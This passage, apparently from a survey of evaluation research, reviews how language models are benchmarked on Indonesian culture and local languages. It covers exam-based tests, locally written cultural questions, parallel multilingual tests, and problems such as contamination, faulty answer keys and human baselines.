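| Fashion design | 70 | 66.2 |
| Office administration | 70 | 69.9 |

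The last of these fails by a tenth of a point. Koto ran every model three times, twice with the answer options shuffled, and accuracy within a profession typically varied by one to three points. The ranking of models on the whole test hardly changed between runs (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order), but on the 96 questions for financial planners the correlation fell to 0.68. IndoCareer is therefore good for ranking models overall, but unreliable for choosing a model for a profession with few questions.

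### INCLUDE and its regional labels

For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gathered 197,243 questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. The questions come from school and university exams, professional certification exams, and tests for driving and boating licences. About 60% were new to research, and the rest came from earlier exam collections in languages such as Arabic, Chinese and Persian. Native speakers compared the extracted questions with the original documents. "Exam" is used loosely here, since EPFL, the Swiss university that led the work, also invites self-assessment tests from textbooks and trivia-style games in its call for contributors, *The INCLUDE Project*.

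Indonesian accounts for 12,013 questions, or 6% of the collection. The smaller version that Romanou and colleagues made for comparing models has 22,635 questions, of which 550 are Indonesian. Neither version includes Javanese, Sundanese or any other Indonesian local language. (Other researchers have since used INCLUDE's Estonian and Lithuanian questions as a yardstick for translated tests.)

GPT-4o scored about 77% across all languages and 79.5% on Indonesian. Its weakest Indonesian subjects were the natural sciences, at 60%, rather than the local subjects. It scored 82% in the humanities and 83% in professional certification. This pattern complicates attempts to measure regional knowledge by comparing scores on regional and general questions.

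INCLUDE's labels make such a comparison possible, at least in principle. Romanou and colleagues assigned a label to each exam, mostly on the basis of its title and subject:

| Label | Typical exam | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Mathematics, physics | 34.4% |
| Explicitly regional | Law, driving licence | 18.8% |
| Cultural | Greek literature, Armenian history | 16.4% |
| Implicitly regional | World history, management | 30.4% |

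But because the labels depend on the subject, differences between them also reflect how hard each subject is. Mathematics and chemistry had the lowest average scores, so region-agnostic questions looked hard for reasons unrelated to geography. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a fairer comparison, between exams on a region's own history and exams on general history from the same region. Across 11,148 questions, GPT-4o did better on general history in every language that had both kinds of exam, except Telugu. Since both exams are in the same language, poor reading can't easily explain the gap. However, exams on national history might be more detailed, and the study doesn't rule that out.

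The successor, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, including 11,045 in Indonesian. This time every question has its own label, which GPT-5.5 assigned. The new labels distinguish two kinds of local fact. Region-anchored facts concern a place but are easy to find in English, such as a major historical event. Region-embedded facts, such as the name of a traditional instrument, appear mainly in local sources. A further label, region-conditional, covers questions whose answer changes with the country, such as a speed limit. The scores below are averages over all 91 languages, with questions in their original language:

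| Model | Agnostic | Conditional | Anchored | Embedded | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |

Region-anchored questions were the easiest of all, so regional questions are not uniformly hard. All four models score 11 to 23 points lower on poorly documented local facts than on well-documented ones. This drop is partly built into the definition, because a question counts as embedded only if English sources are thin. The labels may also be circular, since a model chose them and may have judged a fact obscure because it didn't know it. In a check on 100 questions, GPT-5.5 agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time, slightly more often than the two annotators agreed with each other.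 But the annotators were AI experts who read the questions in English translation, and they may not have known how well local sources in 91 languages cover a fact either.

INCLUDE-2.0 also found that the ranking of models in each language was generally close to the overall ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash led overall and in 55 of the 91 languages. Another model beat it in the other 36, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. The overall ranking is therefore usually a reasonable guide for choosing among these models, although the agreement was weakest in small languages such as Tangale and Jju, both spoken in Nigeria.

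### Answer keys and pass marks

Koto and colleagues defend exams by arguing that expert educators design them and have decades of experience in tracking what pupils can do. Their grade-by-grade results support this. GPT-3.5's score in Indonesian fell as the school grade rose, much as one would expect if the questions get harder. These results also give a fuller picture of the model's proficiency than a single average would.

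A copied exam is less trustworthy than the original, however. For IndoMMLU, the researchers checked that the teachers had copied each answer correctly, but this would not catch answers that were already wrong on the website. Koto took 78% of the IndoCareer questions from Scribd, a site where users share documents, and some of these may be practice papers or unofficial copies. A manual review of 300 questions found 99% of them accurate, which is reassuring, although few people could judge the answers for 22 professions.

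Pass marks are also less informative than they look, because they vary from exam to exam. GPT-4o passed midwifery with 63.3%, where the pass mark is 40, and failed public accountancy with 67.8%, where the pass mark is 75. These results don't show that it knows more about midwifery. The benchmarks also differ from the exams people have to pass, since they drop questions with images, leave out essays and practical work, and mix questions from many different papers. A pass mark is a standard set by examiners, not a measure of what an average pupil would score on this mixture.

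Koto argues that we shouldn't trust health advice from a model that hasn't passed a competency exam. This seems right as a minimum requirement, but passing isn't enough to justify trust. GPT-4o scored 74.8% on the doctors' exam, well above the pass mark of 66, but multiple-choice questions can't show whether it would ask a patient the right questions.

### What the exams leave out

An exam tests what an authority has decided to teach. EPFL's *Beyond translation*, an article about INCLUDE, gives the example of why Alexander the Great burned Persepolis. A Greek account might describe the burning as revenge for the Persian invasion of Greece, while a Persian account might describe it as an insult to Persian culture. An answer key has to settle on one version, so a model that gives a different answer may have learned the subject well, but from sources that favor the other account.

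Schools also teach a more standardized language than people speak, so an exam is unlikely to reward the irregular spelling and language mixing of everyday Javanese. The wording of exam questions also affects scores. About a tenth of IndoMMLU's questions on the Indonesian language use a negative, as in "which of these is not...". On those questions, GPT-3.5's score fell from 62.7% to 58.0%, and that of BLOOMZ, an open model, fell from 50.1% to 39.3%. Part of the score therefore reflects skill at a type of question that people rarely meet outside school.

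Coverage is the most serious limit for Indonesia. IndoMMLU's nine local subjects come from Sumatra, Java, Madura, Bali, Borneo and Sulawesi. None comes from Papua, the Moluccas or the islands east of Bali, though most of the country's languages are in the east. If schools don't teach a language, there are no exams to borrow. But missing exams don't explain every gap. INCLUDE-2.0 has questions in 13 languages from Nigeria and 14 from India, some with fewer than 300 questions each, but from Indonesia it has only Indonesian. IndoMMLU had shown three years earlier that teachers could find over a thousand Sundanese questions in a few days, but it seems that nobody contributed them to INCLUDE-2.0.

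The questions for IndoMMLU came from public web pages, and Koto and colleagues warn that contamination could have inflated GPT-3.5's results. Koto defends IndoCareer on the grounds that 99% of its questions came from PDF and Word files, not directly from web pages. This may lower the risk, but developers can train on such files too, and Koto did not test the models for leaks. Romanou and colleagues took a stronger precaution with the first INCLUDE by holding back most of the questions for gradual release and keeping some in reserve to study leaks later. They estimated slightly less contamination in newly collected questions than in the benchmark as a whole.

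Exams from different countries also differ in difficulty and in their mix of subjects, so GPT-4o's scores of 79.5% in Indonesian and 71.5% in Greek don't show that it knows more about Indonesia than about Greece, or that it reads Indonesian better. Romanou and colleagues accept this limitation as a consequence of the benchmark's main strength, which is that its questions reflect the places they come from. They argue that such questions cannot match one another exactly, and that forcing them to match would bring back the problem that led the team to reject translation. The argument is sound if the aim is to compare several models on the same Indonesian questions, but measuring how much worse a model is in Javanese than in Indonesian requires a parallel benchmark.

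## Questions written by local people about everyday culture

Exam questions miss much of everyday culture because schools rarely teach things like what to wear to a neighbour's funeral or in which month of a pregnancy the family should hold a ceremony. An alternative is to ask people who live with these customs to write the questions. Indonesia had two tests written this way by 2024, one of which covers individual provinces. Researchers have since taken the same approach worldwide for a test called Global PIQA.

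### Twenty-two writers in eleven provinces

For *IndoCulture*, Koto, Mahendra and colleagues (2024) chose 22 writers from 58 applicants, two for each of eleven provinces from Aceh in the far west to Papua in the far east. Papua now consists of six provinces, but most are new, so the team treated it as one. Every writer had lived in their province for at least ten years. They were a fairly narrow group in other ways, since all were between 21 and 35 and 19 had a university degree.

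All the writers worked from the same list of 12 topics, divided into 66 subtopics, with a quota for each. Food had the largest quota, at 22 questions per writer, followed by weddings with 20. Traditional games had the smallest, with five. The other topics included death, farming, family relationships and religious holidays. Each writer had two months to produce 150 questions.

A question has an opening sentence and three possible continuations. In one from North Sumatra, Mrs Gabe wants to buy cloth as a gift for her daughter-in-law, and the options are *kain ulos*, *kain koffo* and *kain lantung* (*kain* means "cloth"). Ulos is the traditional cloth of the Batak people of North Sumatra, while the other two come from elsewhere in Indonesia. The team wanted wrong options like these, which had to be plausible and ideally right in some other region.

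The writers produced 3,162 questions. Each writer then answered the questions written by the other writer from their province, and was allowed to look up the answers. The team discarded every question that the second writer got wrong, which left 2,801. Two of the researchers then corrected the language and removed questions that were badly written, too obvious or ambiguous. Of the 2,429 that remained, 1,847 are about customs specific to one province, and the rest are about customs that Indonesians share more widely.

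### Results by province

Koto and colleagues tested 27 models. When the prompt named the province, GPT-4 scored 75.9% and the largest version of Llama 3, an open model, scored 73.3%. Guessing would earn 33.3%. Merak, the best of the models built for Indonesian, reached only 53.2%. Both leading models did 12 or 13 points worse on the province-specific questions than on the others, and their scores on the province-specific questions varied widely:

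| Province | Province-specific questions | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bali | 184 | 86.7% | 89.4% |
| West Java | 134 | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| Aceh | 174 | 68.4% | 73.6% |
| North Sumatra | 196 | 67.5% | 73.2% |
| Central Java | 114 | 67.1% | 72.9% |
| Papua | 223 | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| South Sulawesi | 167 | 66.9% | 70.6% |
| East Nusa Tenggara | 75 | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| South Borneo | 195 | 66.9% | 67.4% |
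| West Sumatra | 223 | 64.6% | 63.7% |
| East Java | 162 | 57.4% | 63.4% |

The margin of error is about 6 points for the larger provinces and 11 for East Nusa Tenggara. Bali is therefore clearly ahead of West Sumatra, but the provinces in the middle of the table are too close to rank reliably.

Koto and colleagues suggest that people have written more about Bali, because of tourism, and about West Java, because it is next to Jakarta. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why East Java comes last, since East Java is one of the most populous provinces and contains Surabaya, the country's second-largest city. The scores may also differ because some writers set harder questions than others. With only two writers per province, we can't tell whether a low score means that models do badly on that province's culture in general or that its writers were good at finding obscure customs.

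GPT-4 also scored higher on province-specific questions about art (82.5%) and food (77.3%) than on those about family relationships and death (about 63% each). Dances and dishes have names, and tourists and food writers describe them, so they probably appear more often in training text than the rules about who may marry whom or who inherits.

### Naming the province

The team also asked every question without a location, and with only "Indonesia" as the location:

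| Model | No location | "Indonesia" | Province named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.5% | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| Merak 7B | 51.9% | 53.1% | 53.2% |

GPT-4 scored almost 7 points higher when the prompt named the province. Without the province, the question about Mrs Gabe has three defensible answers, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks information about Batak cloth. Other questions already reveal the location, such as one about a groom in traditional Acehnese clothing. The gain shows that GPT-4 had information about some customs that it failed to apply until the prompt named the province. Merak gained little, probably because it had less information about particular provinces.

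The form of the question mattered even more for some models. Komodo, another Indonesian model, scored 46.1% when the team compared the probabilities of the completed sentences, but 36.1% when it had to choose a letter. For 200 of the questions, the team also had three models write out an answer and explain it. Llama 3 and GPT-4 answered about 70% correctly, although 29% of Llama 3's responses and 34% of GPT-4's paired a right answer with a faulty explanation. Merak, which had scored 53.2% on the multiple-choice version, answered only 29.5% correctly and gave a right answer with a sound explanation only 4.5% of the time.

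Translating the questions into English didn't help either. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-4 scored 77% in Indonesian and 68% after machine translation. The translation had turned the *pupuik*, a West Sumatran musical instrument, into "fertiliser" (*pupuk* in Indonesian). After people corrected the translations, GPT-4 scored 72%. The remaining five-point difference could easily be chance in a sample this small.

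### COPAL-ID and the view from Jakarta

The other early test is about cause and effect. For *COPAL-ID*, Wibowo, Fuadi and colleagues (2023) had five Indonesians who knew Jakarta's culture well write 559 questions, each with a premise and two possible causes or effects. In one question, a man has updated his KK, the official document that lists the members of a household. The correct cause is that he has just got married, rather than that he has just graduated. In another, a family's child has won a place at UI, one of the country's top universities. The family is likely to eat *nasi kuning*, the yellow rice served at celebrations, rather than *nasi uduk*, which people often have for breakfast.

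Two other writers answered each question without seeing the answer key, and all five writers discussed any question that either of them got wrong or objected to. The writers then rephrased the whole set in Jakartan Indonesian, the everyday speech of the capital. A separate group of people familiar with Jakarta scored about 95% on both versions.

Already in 2023, GPT-4 scored 92.1% in standard Indonesian and 91.1% in Jakartan, close to the human scores. The best open model, Sailor, which was built for Southeast Asian languages, fell from 73.9% in standard Indonesian to 66.1% in Jakartan. Each question has only two options, so Sailor's scores correspond to about 48 and 32 after correction for chance. Sailor evidently had trouble with Jakartan speech as well as with local knowledge.

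Telling GPT-4 to answer as an Indonesian accustomed to Jakartan culture raised its COPAL-ID score by one to four points. As with IndoCulture, a model may know a custom but need to be told whose customs the question is about. Wibowo and colleagues chose Jakarta because norms vary so much across Indonesia, and they don't claim to cover other regions. A high score is therefore evidence only about Jakarta, even though the questions are in the national language.

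### Faults that came to light later

When Aji and Cohn prepared both tests for translation into local languages, they found problems that the original checks had missed. They used only the roughly 570 IndoCulture questions that aren't specific to a province. They removed 61 of these, corrected typing errors in 12 and replaced wrong options in 13, including the rocket to the local market mentioned earlier. Some of the 61 were repetitive. Others tested ordinary good manners rather than culture, such as a question about what to do when a close relative has just died, where the right answer was to help the family and a wrong one was to insult them.

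More than a tenth of these questions were thus still unfit for use after two rounds of checking. Easy questions of this kind also raise scores, so they may explain part of the 12- or 13-point gap between general and province-specific questions. The larger, province-specific part of IndoCulture did not go through this cleaning.

A native speaker who had lived in Jakarta removed about a third of the questions from COPAL-ID, leaving 365. The removed questions depended so heavily on life in Jakarta that translating them into Buginese or Acehnese would have made little sense.

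### Turning one question into two steps

A model can sometimes answer a cultural question by matching one word with another, such as "North Sumatra" with "ulos". In *No Shortcuts to Culture*, Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to make this harder by hiding the name of the province. They built their test, ID-MoCQA, by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the 1,847 province-specific questions in IndoCulture.

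The model first rewrites the opening sentence as a question about what type of traditional cloth Mrs Gabe buys for her daughter-in-law. It then adds a clue to the location, such as "in the region where Tor-tor dance is performed during important ceremonies". The person or model taking the test has to work out that the dance belongs to North Sumatra and then choose the cloth. The three options and the correct answer come from IndoCulture.

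There are six kinds of clue:

| Clue | How it identifies the province |
|---|---|
| Entity | A person or thing, such as the Tor-tor dance |
| Geographical | A place that lies in only one province |
| Temporal | An event with a date or period |
| Commonsense | A short "if" scenario that describes local customs |
| Comparison | A ranking, such as the third-highest number of heritage sites |
| Intersection | Two conditions that only one province meets |

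Applying all six to every question in both Indonesian and English gave 22,164 versions. In a sample of 3,000, people rated 57% as acceptable without changes but found significant errors in 26%, such as false facts or clues that gave away the answer. Comparison clues had the highest rate of significant errors, 68%, because Claude often got the rankings wrong.

The team couldn't check every version by hand, so it used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself as judges. The team kept a version if at least two judges rated it acceptable and none reported a significant error. Claude then rewrote questions that named the province or repeated the wording of an option, and translated questions that remained in only one language. Finally, three Indonesians rated how natural the questions sounded, and the team manually revised the 7% or 8% that sounded unnatural. The finished test has 7,795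 questions in each language.

The model judges were useful but far from perfect. In the team's comparison, human annotators rejected about 22% of the versions that the models had accepted. The later checks dealt mainly with structure and language, so some false or ambiguous clues probably remain. These clues may not have mattered much, because people and the best models both identified the intended province at least 95% of the time.

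### Scores on the two-step questions

Three Indonesian graduates answered all 7,795 questions without looking anything up. They named the right province 95.1% of the time but chose the right answer only 70.0% of the time, with individual scores from 66.6% to 75.3%. The models scored as follows:

| Model | Indonesian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 80.7% |
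| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.8% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67.5% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 54.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.2% | 54.7% |
| Merak 7B | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| SeaLLM 7B | 51.0% | 51.6% |

The two regional models, Merak and SeaLLM, both did slightly worse in Indonesian than in English. Asking the three strongest models to reason step by step raised their scores by one to three points on average.

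Merak and SeaLLM scored about 53% on IndoCulture and 51% on ID-MoCQA, a fall that Permadi and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of reasoning in two steps. But the 53% includes IndoCulture's easier general questions, which ID-MoCQA leaves out. On the province-specific questions alone, Merak's scores by province average about 50%, so hiding the province did not make the questions noticeably harder for it. The same calculation gives about 70% for Llama 3 70B, close to the 71.5% that its successor scored on ID-MoCQA. Almost all the difficulty is in the second step, which is the original IndoCulture question.

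The design doesn't fully prevent shortcuts either. The percentages above count only the final answer. Merak named the right province about two thirds of the time and got both steps right on roughly 37% of the questions. When it named the wrong province, it still chose the right answer nearly half the time, compared with a third expected from guessing. For example, one question asks which traditional drink Budi would buy as a souvenir in a province that enforces Islamic law, but the only drink among the options is *kopi Gayo*, a coffee. The annotators noticed this but rated it a minor problem.

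### Who pays at a Minangkabau wedding

The strongest models fail on questions like one from West Sumatra about which family gives the customary money when a couple agree to marry. The question includes a clue pointing to the province, where people trace descent through the mother.

The first step is easy, and the models recognised West Sumatra, home of the matrilineal Minangkabau. The second step requires knowledge of *bajapuik*, a custom in which the bride's family gives money, *uang japuik*, to the groom's family. *Japuik* means "fetch". A husband traditionally moves in with his wife's family, so they come to fetch him. GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 all answered that the groom's family pays the bride. They applied the patrilineal arrangement that is more common in Indonesia and in much of the world.

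Permadi and colleagues found the same tendency elsewhere. When asked what someone would eat at a casual meal out in Aceh, the models chose *kuah beulangong*, an elaborate ceremonial curry, over *sate matang*, an everyday grilled meat. They also placed an Acehnese pregnancy ceremony in the eighth month instead of the third, perhaps because many better-known ceremonies take place in the seventh. The models seem to choose the best-documented custom over the one that fits the situation. If missing text is the cause, supplying it should help, and researchers have tried adding journal articles to prompts and training data.

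### Shared errors: bias or a bad answer key?

When the three strongest models all got a question wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option. Permadi and colleagues take this as a sign of shared bias. The agreement is certainly too frequent to come from guessing, because each question has two wrong options and three models that all guessed wrong would agree only a quarter of the time.

However, a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern. If the key is wrong, models that have learned the custom will all choose the same "wrong" answer. Questions that every good model appears to get wrong are therefore the ones to check for errors in the key.

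Some of the published examples are open to doubt. In one, about what a family in North Sumatra does after a burial, the models' answer was that the family holds prayers at home for seven nights, an Islamic custom. The answer key gives visiting the grave to scatter flowers, which Permadi and colleagues describe as a Christian Batak practice. But most people in North Sumatra are Muslim, so the models' answer is at least as good unless the question makes clear that the family is Christian. In another example, the answer key gives people in Papua selling pigs by the kilogram at Wosi market, while the models' answer was that they share the meat with relatives and neighbours. The practice at one market is unlikely to be the rule for a region of six provinces.

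Even the wedding example has a weakness, because *bajapuik* is associated mainly with coastal Pariaman, not with all Minangkabau. The answer key is therefore too broad if the question refers to West Sumatra as a whole. The models' answer still looks worse, since it reverses who pays whom in the place where the custom is best known. Bias seems the better explanation for the mismatch between the models' answer and the key here, whereas the North Sumatran mismatch seems better explained by a problem with the key.

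One person wrote each answer in IndoCulture and another checked it, and both might come from the same district or religious community. To settle the disputed questions, researchers could ask several new people from each province, without showing them the answer key, whether more than one answer is acceptable.

### What a human score means

Locals score 100% on IndoCulture, and graduates score 70% on ID-MoCQA, which is built from IndoCulture questions. These scores are compatible because they measure different things.

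The score is 100% because Koto and colleagues kept only the questions that the second local writer answered correctly. Before this selection, the second writers answered 2,801 of 3,162 questions correctly, or 89%, and they were allowed to look things up. Some of the discarded questions were presumably faulty rather than difficult, but 89% still gives a better idea of how often one young, educated local agrees with another about their province's customs.

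The 70% comes from three people who answered questions about eleven provinces without access to sources. Most of the questions were therefore about provinces they weren't from. On Bali, West Java and Central Java, which most Indonesians know fairly well, they averaged 84% and the strongest models 86%. On more remote provinces such as Papua and Aceh, they scored 65% and the models 77%.

GPT-5 therefore knows more about the customs of eleven provinces than a typical graduate does, but this doesn't show that it knows more about Minangkabau weddings than a Minangkabau person does. The comparison with graduates suits, for example, a civil servant from Jakarta who wants advice before moving to Papua. For people in Papua who want a model to understand their lives, the standard should be other people in Papua, and neither test has measured how well they would do on questions that hadn't been selected.

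COPAL-ID's 95% is the most reliable of the three human baselines. The people who took the test knew the culture and hadn't written the questions, and no questions were removed because of their mistakes.

### A model that wrote its own test

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in both languages on a test that it had helped to judge, corrected and partly translated. It had also written the clues, though local people had written the options and the answers. Its advantage from this is probably small. Its clues would naturally refer to facts it had learned, which helps with the first step, naming the right province. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 also named the right province more than 96% of the time, so Claude could gain little there.

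Claude's role as a judge is a subtler problem. It could veto any question it judged to contain a significant error, and it may have vetoed some whose answers were correct but differed from its own, which would remove questions it was likely to get wrong. GPT-5 took no part in making the test and finished only 0.6 points behind Claude in Indonesian, while DeepSeek-V3 was also a judge and finished five points behind. These results suggest that judging gave no large advantage. Still, a lead of 0.6 points doesn't show that Claude is more accurate about Indonesia than GPT-5.

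Contamination could matter more. IndoCulture had been public since 2024, and rewriting the questions left the options unchanged. The training data for any of the newer models may have included those options and the answers. The graduates had no such help, so contamination would exaggerate the models' lead over them.

### Judging by local values

*Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) tests views on what people should do rather than knowledge of local customs. Pancasila is Indonesia's state ideology, and its five principles are religion, humanity, unity, democracy and social justice. The team used GPT-4o to turn news stories from 2024 into 1,834 dilemmas, each with four possible courses of action and no right answer. They then recruited 185 Indonesians, five of whom answered each question.

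A model's score on a question is the share of the five respondents who chose the same option, so it scores 0.4 if two of them did. Always choosing the most popular option would give an average of 0.616, which the team calls the human baseline, and choosing at random would give 0.25. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.515. Models did worst on questions about religion and unity.

Supryadi and colleagues see a substantial gap between the models and Indonesian values. But Indonesians also disagree with each other, so being Indonesian isn't enough to score 0.616. The team reports a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.19 among respondents, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. If the four options are about equally popular, two random respondents would choose the same one about 39% of the time (0.25 + 0.19 × 0.75). GPT-5.4 therefore agreed with the average respondent more often than another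 respondent would have. The models may still be too uniform. When they wrote their own answers, most of them proposed cooperative solutions over 75% of the time, whereas people's choices were more varied. However, the people had chosen from a list, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

### Repeating stereotypes

A model can also appear to know a group's culture when it is only repeating what others believe about that group. For *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 pairs of sentences that differ only in a word or phrase, such as one calling Sundanese people friendly and another calling them cold. At least three of five Indonesians had to recognise the stereotype. The team then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence. A model with no preference would do so half the time.

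Further training on regional languages tended to increase models' preference for stereotypes. Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model built on Qwen 2.5, preferred them more often than the original by about six points on average. A model that learns about customs from local text can also learn local prejudices from it. Models often scored close to 50% in Javanese and Makassarese, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were unbiased, because a model that barely understands the sentences would also score near 50%.

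Tests with paired sentences work only for groups that are the subject of well-known stereotypes. To include smaller groups, Hanif and colleagues also had models assign good or bad labels to members of 336 groups, including ethnic groups, religions and universities. In one example, a model described the Korowai, a small people in Papua, as lawless and the Sundanese, Indonesia's second-largest ethnic group, as law-abiding. An accuracy score on IndoCulture would not reveal these biases, and a stereotyped answer can even count as correct there if it matches the answer key.

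## The same questions put in many local languages

GPT-3.5 did worse on IndoMMLU's Sundanese exams than on its Indonesian ones, but the two sets have different questions, so the Sundanese exams may just have been harder. A parallel benchmark avoids this problem because it has the same questions in every language. If a model does much worse in Buginese than in Indonesian on such a benchmark, the cause is either the language itself or faults in the translation, since the subject matter is the same.

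*Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers asked Jev, a cheap commercial model that sorts texts into categories, to label 400 Buginese sentences from reviews and comments as positive, negative or neutral. Its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher on the same sentences in Indonesian, or about 150 more correct labels. Jev could evidently do the task, but it often failed when the text was in Buginese.

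### FLORES, Belebele and NusaX

Three earlier parallel tests include languages of Indonesia:

| Test | Task | Original language | Languages of Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | Translation | English | Indonesian, Acehnese, Balinese, Banjarese, Buginese, Javanese, Minangkabau, Sundanese |
| Belebele | Reading comprehension | English | Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese |
| NusaX | Sentiment, translation | Indonesian | Indonesian, Acehnese, Balinese, Banjarese, Buginese, Javanese, Madurese, Minangkabau, Ngaju, Sundanese, Toba Batak |

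FLORES-200 consists of sentences with human translations in about 200 languages. Meta developed it alongside NLLB-200, a translation model that handles the same languages, including the seven local ones in the table. *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023) adds 900 four-option questions about 488 short passages taken from FLORES-200, according to *Transport and Merge* (2026). The subjects of both tests come from English texts, and any errors in the FLORES translations carry over into Belebele.

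For *NusaX*, Winata, Aji and colleagues (2022) started from Indonesian instead. They took 1,000 comments and reviews from sites such as Twitter and TripAdvisor, and native speakers translated them into ten local languages. A second translator checked each translation. To test whether the checkers would notice errors, the team deleted a run of words from 5% of the sentences.

A comparison between languages is fair only if the sentences are still equally easy after translation. If the Buginese translators had blurred the difference between praise and complaint, any reader would do worse in Buginese. Fadli and colleagues' results offer a way to check. They trained a simple classifier, which only counts words, on 500 labelled sentences in each language. It starts with no knowledge of any language, so its score depends mostly on how plainly the sentences express an opinion. The figures below are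 F1 scores, which resemble accuracy but give each category equal weight:

| Language | Word-counting classifier | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 73.7 | 87.1 |
| Minangkabau | 74.4 | 85.4 |
| Sundanese | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| Balinese | 76.3 | 79.6 |
| Banjarese | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Ngaju | 73.4 | 77.5 |
| Acehnese | 77.4 | 77.0 |
| Toba Batak | 76.0 | 71.9 |
| Madurese | 75.0 | 71.1 |
| Buginese | 75.9 | 51.4 |

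The classifier's best and worst scores are 4 points apart, while Jev's are 36 points apart. The translations seem to be about equally easy, so the differences in Jev's scores must come mainly from what it had learned before the test. Larger models do better: on a sample of the sentences, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 89.0 across the ten languages plus Indonesian and English, compared with 78.3 for Jev. Its score in Buginese could still be weak despite the high average.

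### The six tasks of LoraxBench

A word-counting classifier does well on sentiment, which suggests that the task is easy. LoraxBench (Aji and Cohn, 2025) has six tasks in Indonesian and 19 local languages. Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese each have a casual and a polite version, for 23 language versions in all.

| Task | What the model does | Source | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Chooses the likelier of two causes or effects | COPAL-ID | 365 |
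| Cultural questions | Chooses one of three continuations | IndoCulture | 510 |
| Language inference | Decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | IndoNLI | 1,446 |
| Reading comprehension | Finds the answer to a question in a passage | TyDi QA | 564 |
| Open questions | Answers the same questions without the passage | TyDi QA | 558 |
| Translation | Translates a sentence into Indonesian | IndoNLI | 251 |

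All four sources were originally in Indonesian. The questions from TyDi QA are about Indonesian Wikipedia articles, and experts wrote the inference questions to test reasoning about things like dates and quantities. Aji and Cohn left six reading questions out of the open task because the questions made no sense without their passage or had answers that change over time, such as who the youngest chess grandmaster is.

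The table of test sizes in the paper adds up to 84,711 items, but the text gives 84,895. The difference is eight questions in each of 23 versions, so the text may have been written before eight questions were removed. Either total makes the benchmark sound larger than it is, because there are only about 2,900 different questions. A model's causal reasoning score in one language has a margin of error of up to 5 points.

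Between 8 and 31 native speakers translated each version, for about $0.80 a sentence. Another native speaker reviewed each translation for $0.30. A script also flagged translations that were unusually long or short, or whose numbers didn't match the original, and translators redid the faulty ones.

Aji and Cohn tried several prompts. The basic one contains only the question. In another, they told the model that the language resembles Indonesian and asked it to think of Indonesian equivalents for unfamiliar words. In a third, they supplied translations of individual words from a bilingual word list. For open models, they also compared the probabilities of the possible answers.

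The extra help generally lowered scores. Aji and Cohn suspect that one cause was false friends, words that look Indonesian but mean something else. The word list also often gave several meanings without indicating which one applied. The extra help did less harm in translation. Solved examples did help in reading comprehension, the only task where the researchers tried them.

Each model's reported score is its best result from all the prompts, which inflates the scores of weak models. A model that guesses on the causal task averages 50%, but the best of four independent rounds would average nearly 53%. Scores in the low fifties are therefore no evidence that a model does better than guessing.

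### Where the fall appears

Most models do visibly worse in the local languages than in Indonesian, but Aji and Cohn show the scores for most languages only in charts. They give exact figures for the three languages with two registers. (Every column in those tables carries the label for Javanese, but the text gives the order of the languages.) These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest models tested, in the casual versions:

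| Task | Javanese | Sundanese | Madurese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 91.8% | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| Language inference | 83.1% | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| Cultural questions | 77.3% | 81.4% | 63.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 74.1% | 68.7% | 73.4% |
| Open questions | 16.5% | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| Translation (not a percentage) | 85.5 | 78.6 | 75.9 |

Gemini scores 16 points lower in Madurese than in Javanese on causal reasoning, or 31 points lower after correction for chance, but less than one point lower on reading comprehension. Someone who used only the reading test would conclude that Gemini reads Madurese as well as Javanese.

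Aji and Cohn say this is because a model can often find the answer without fully understanding the question. If a question begins with "who" and the passage names one person, that person is probably the answer. The open questions remove this shortcut because they come without the passages. Gemini answered 30% fewer of them correctly in Madurese than in Javanese. Gemma 3 12B, an open model, shows a similar pattern. Its reading score was only 4 points lower in Madurese, but its open-question score was 5.7%, compared with 9.5% in Javanese.

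This also applies to Belebele, whose questions come with a passage too. Its wrong options may make simple matching harder, but a small score gap between Indonesian and Javanese on such a test is still weak evidence that a model handles the two equally well.

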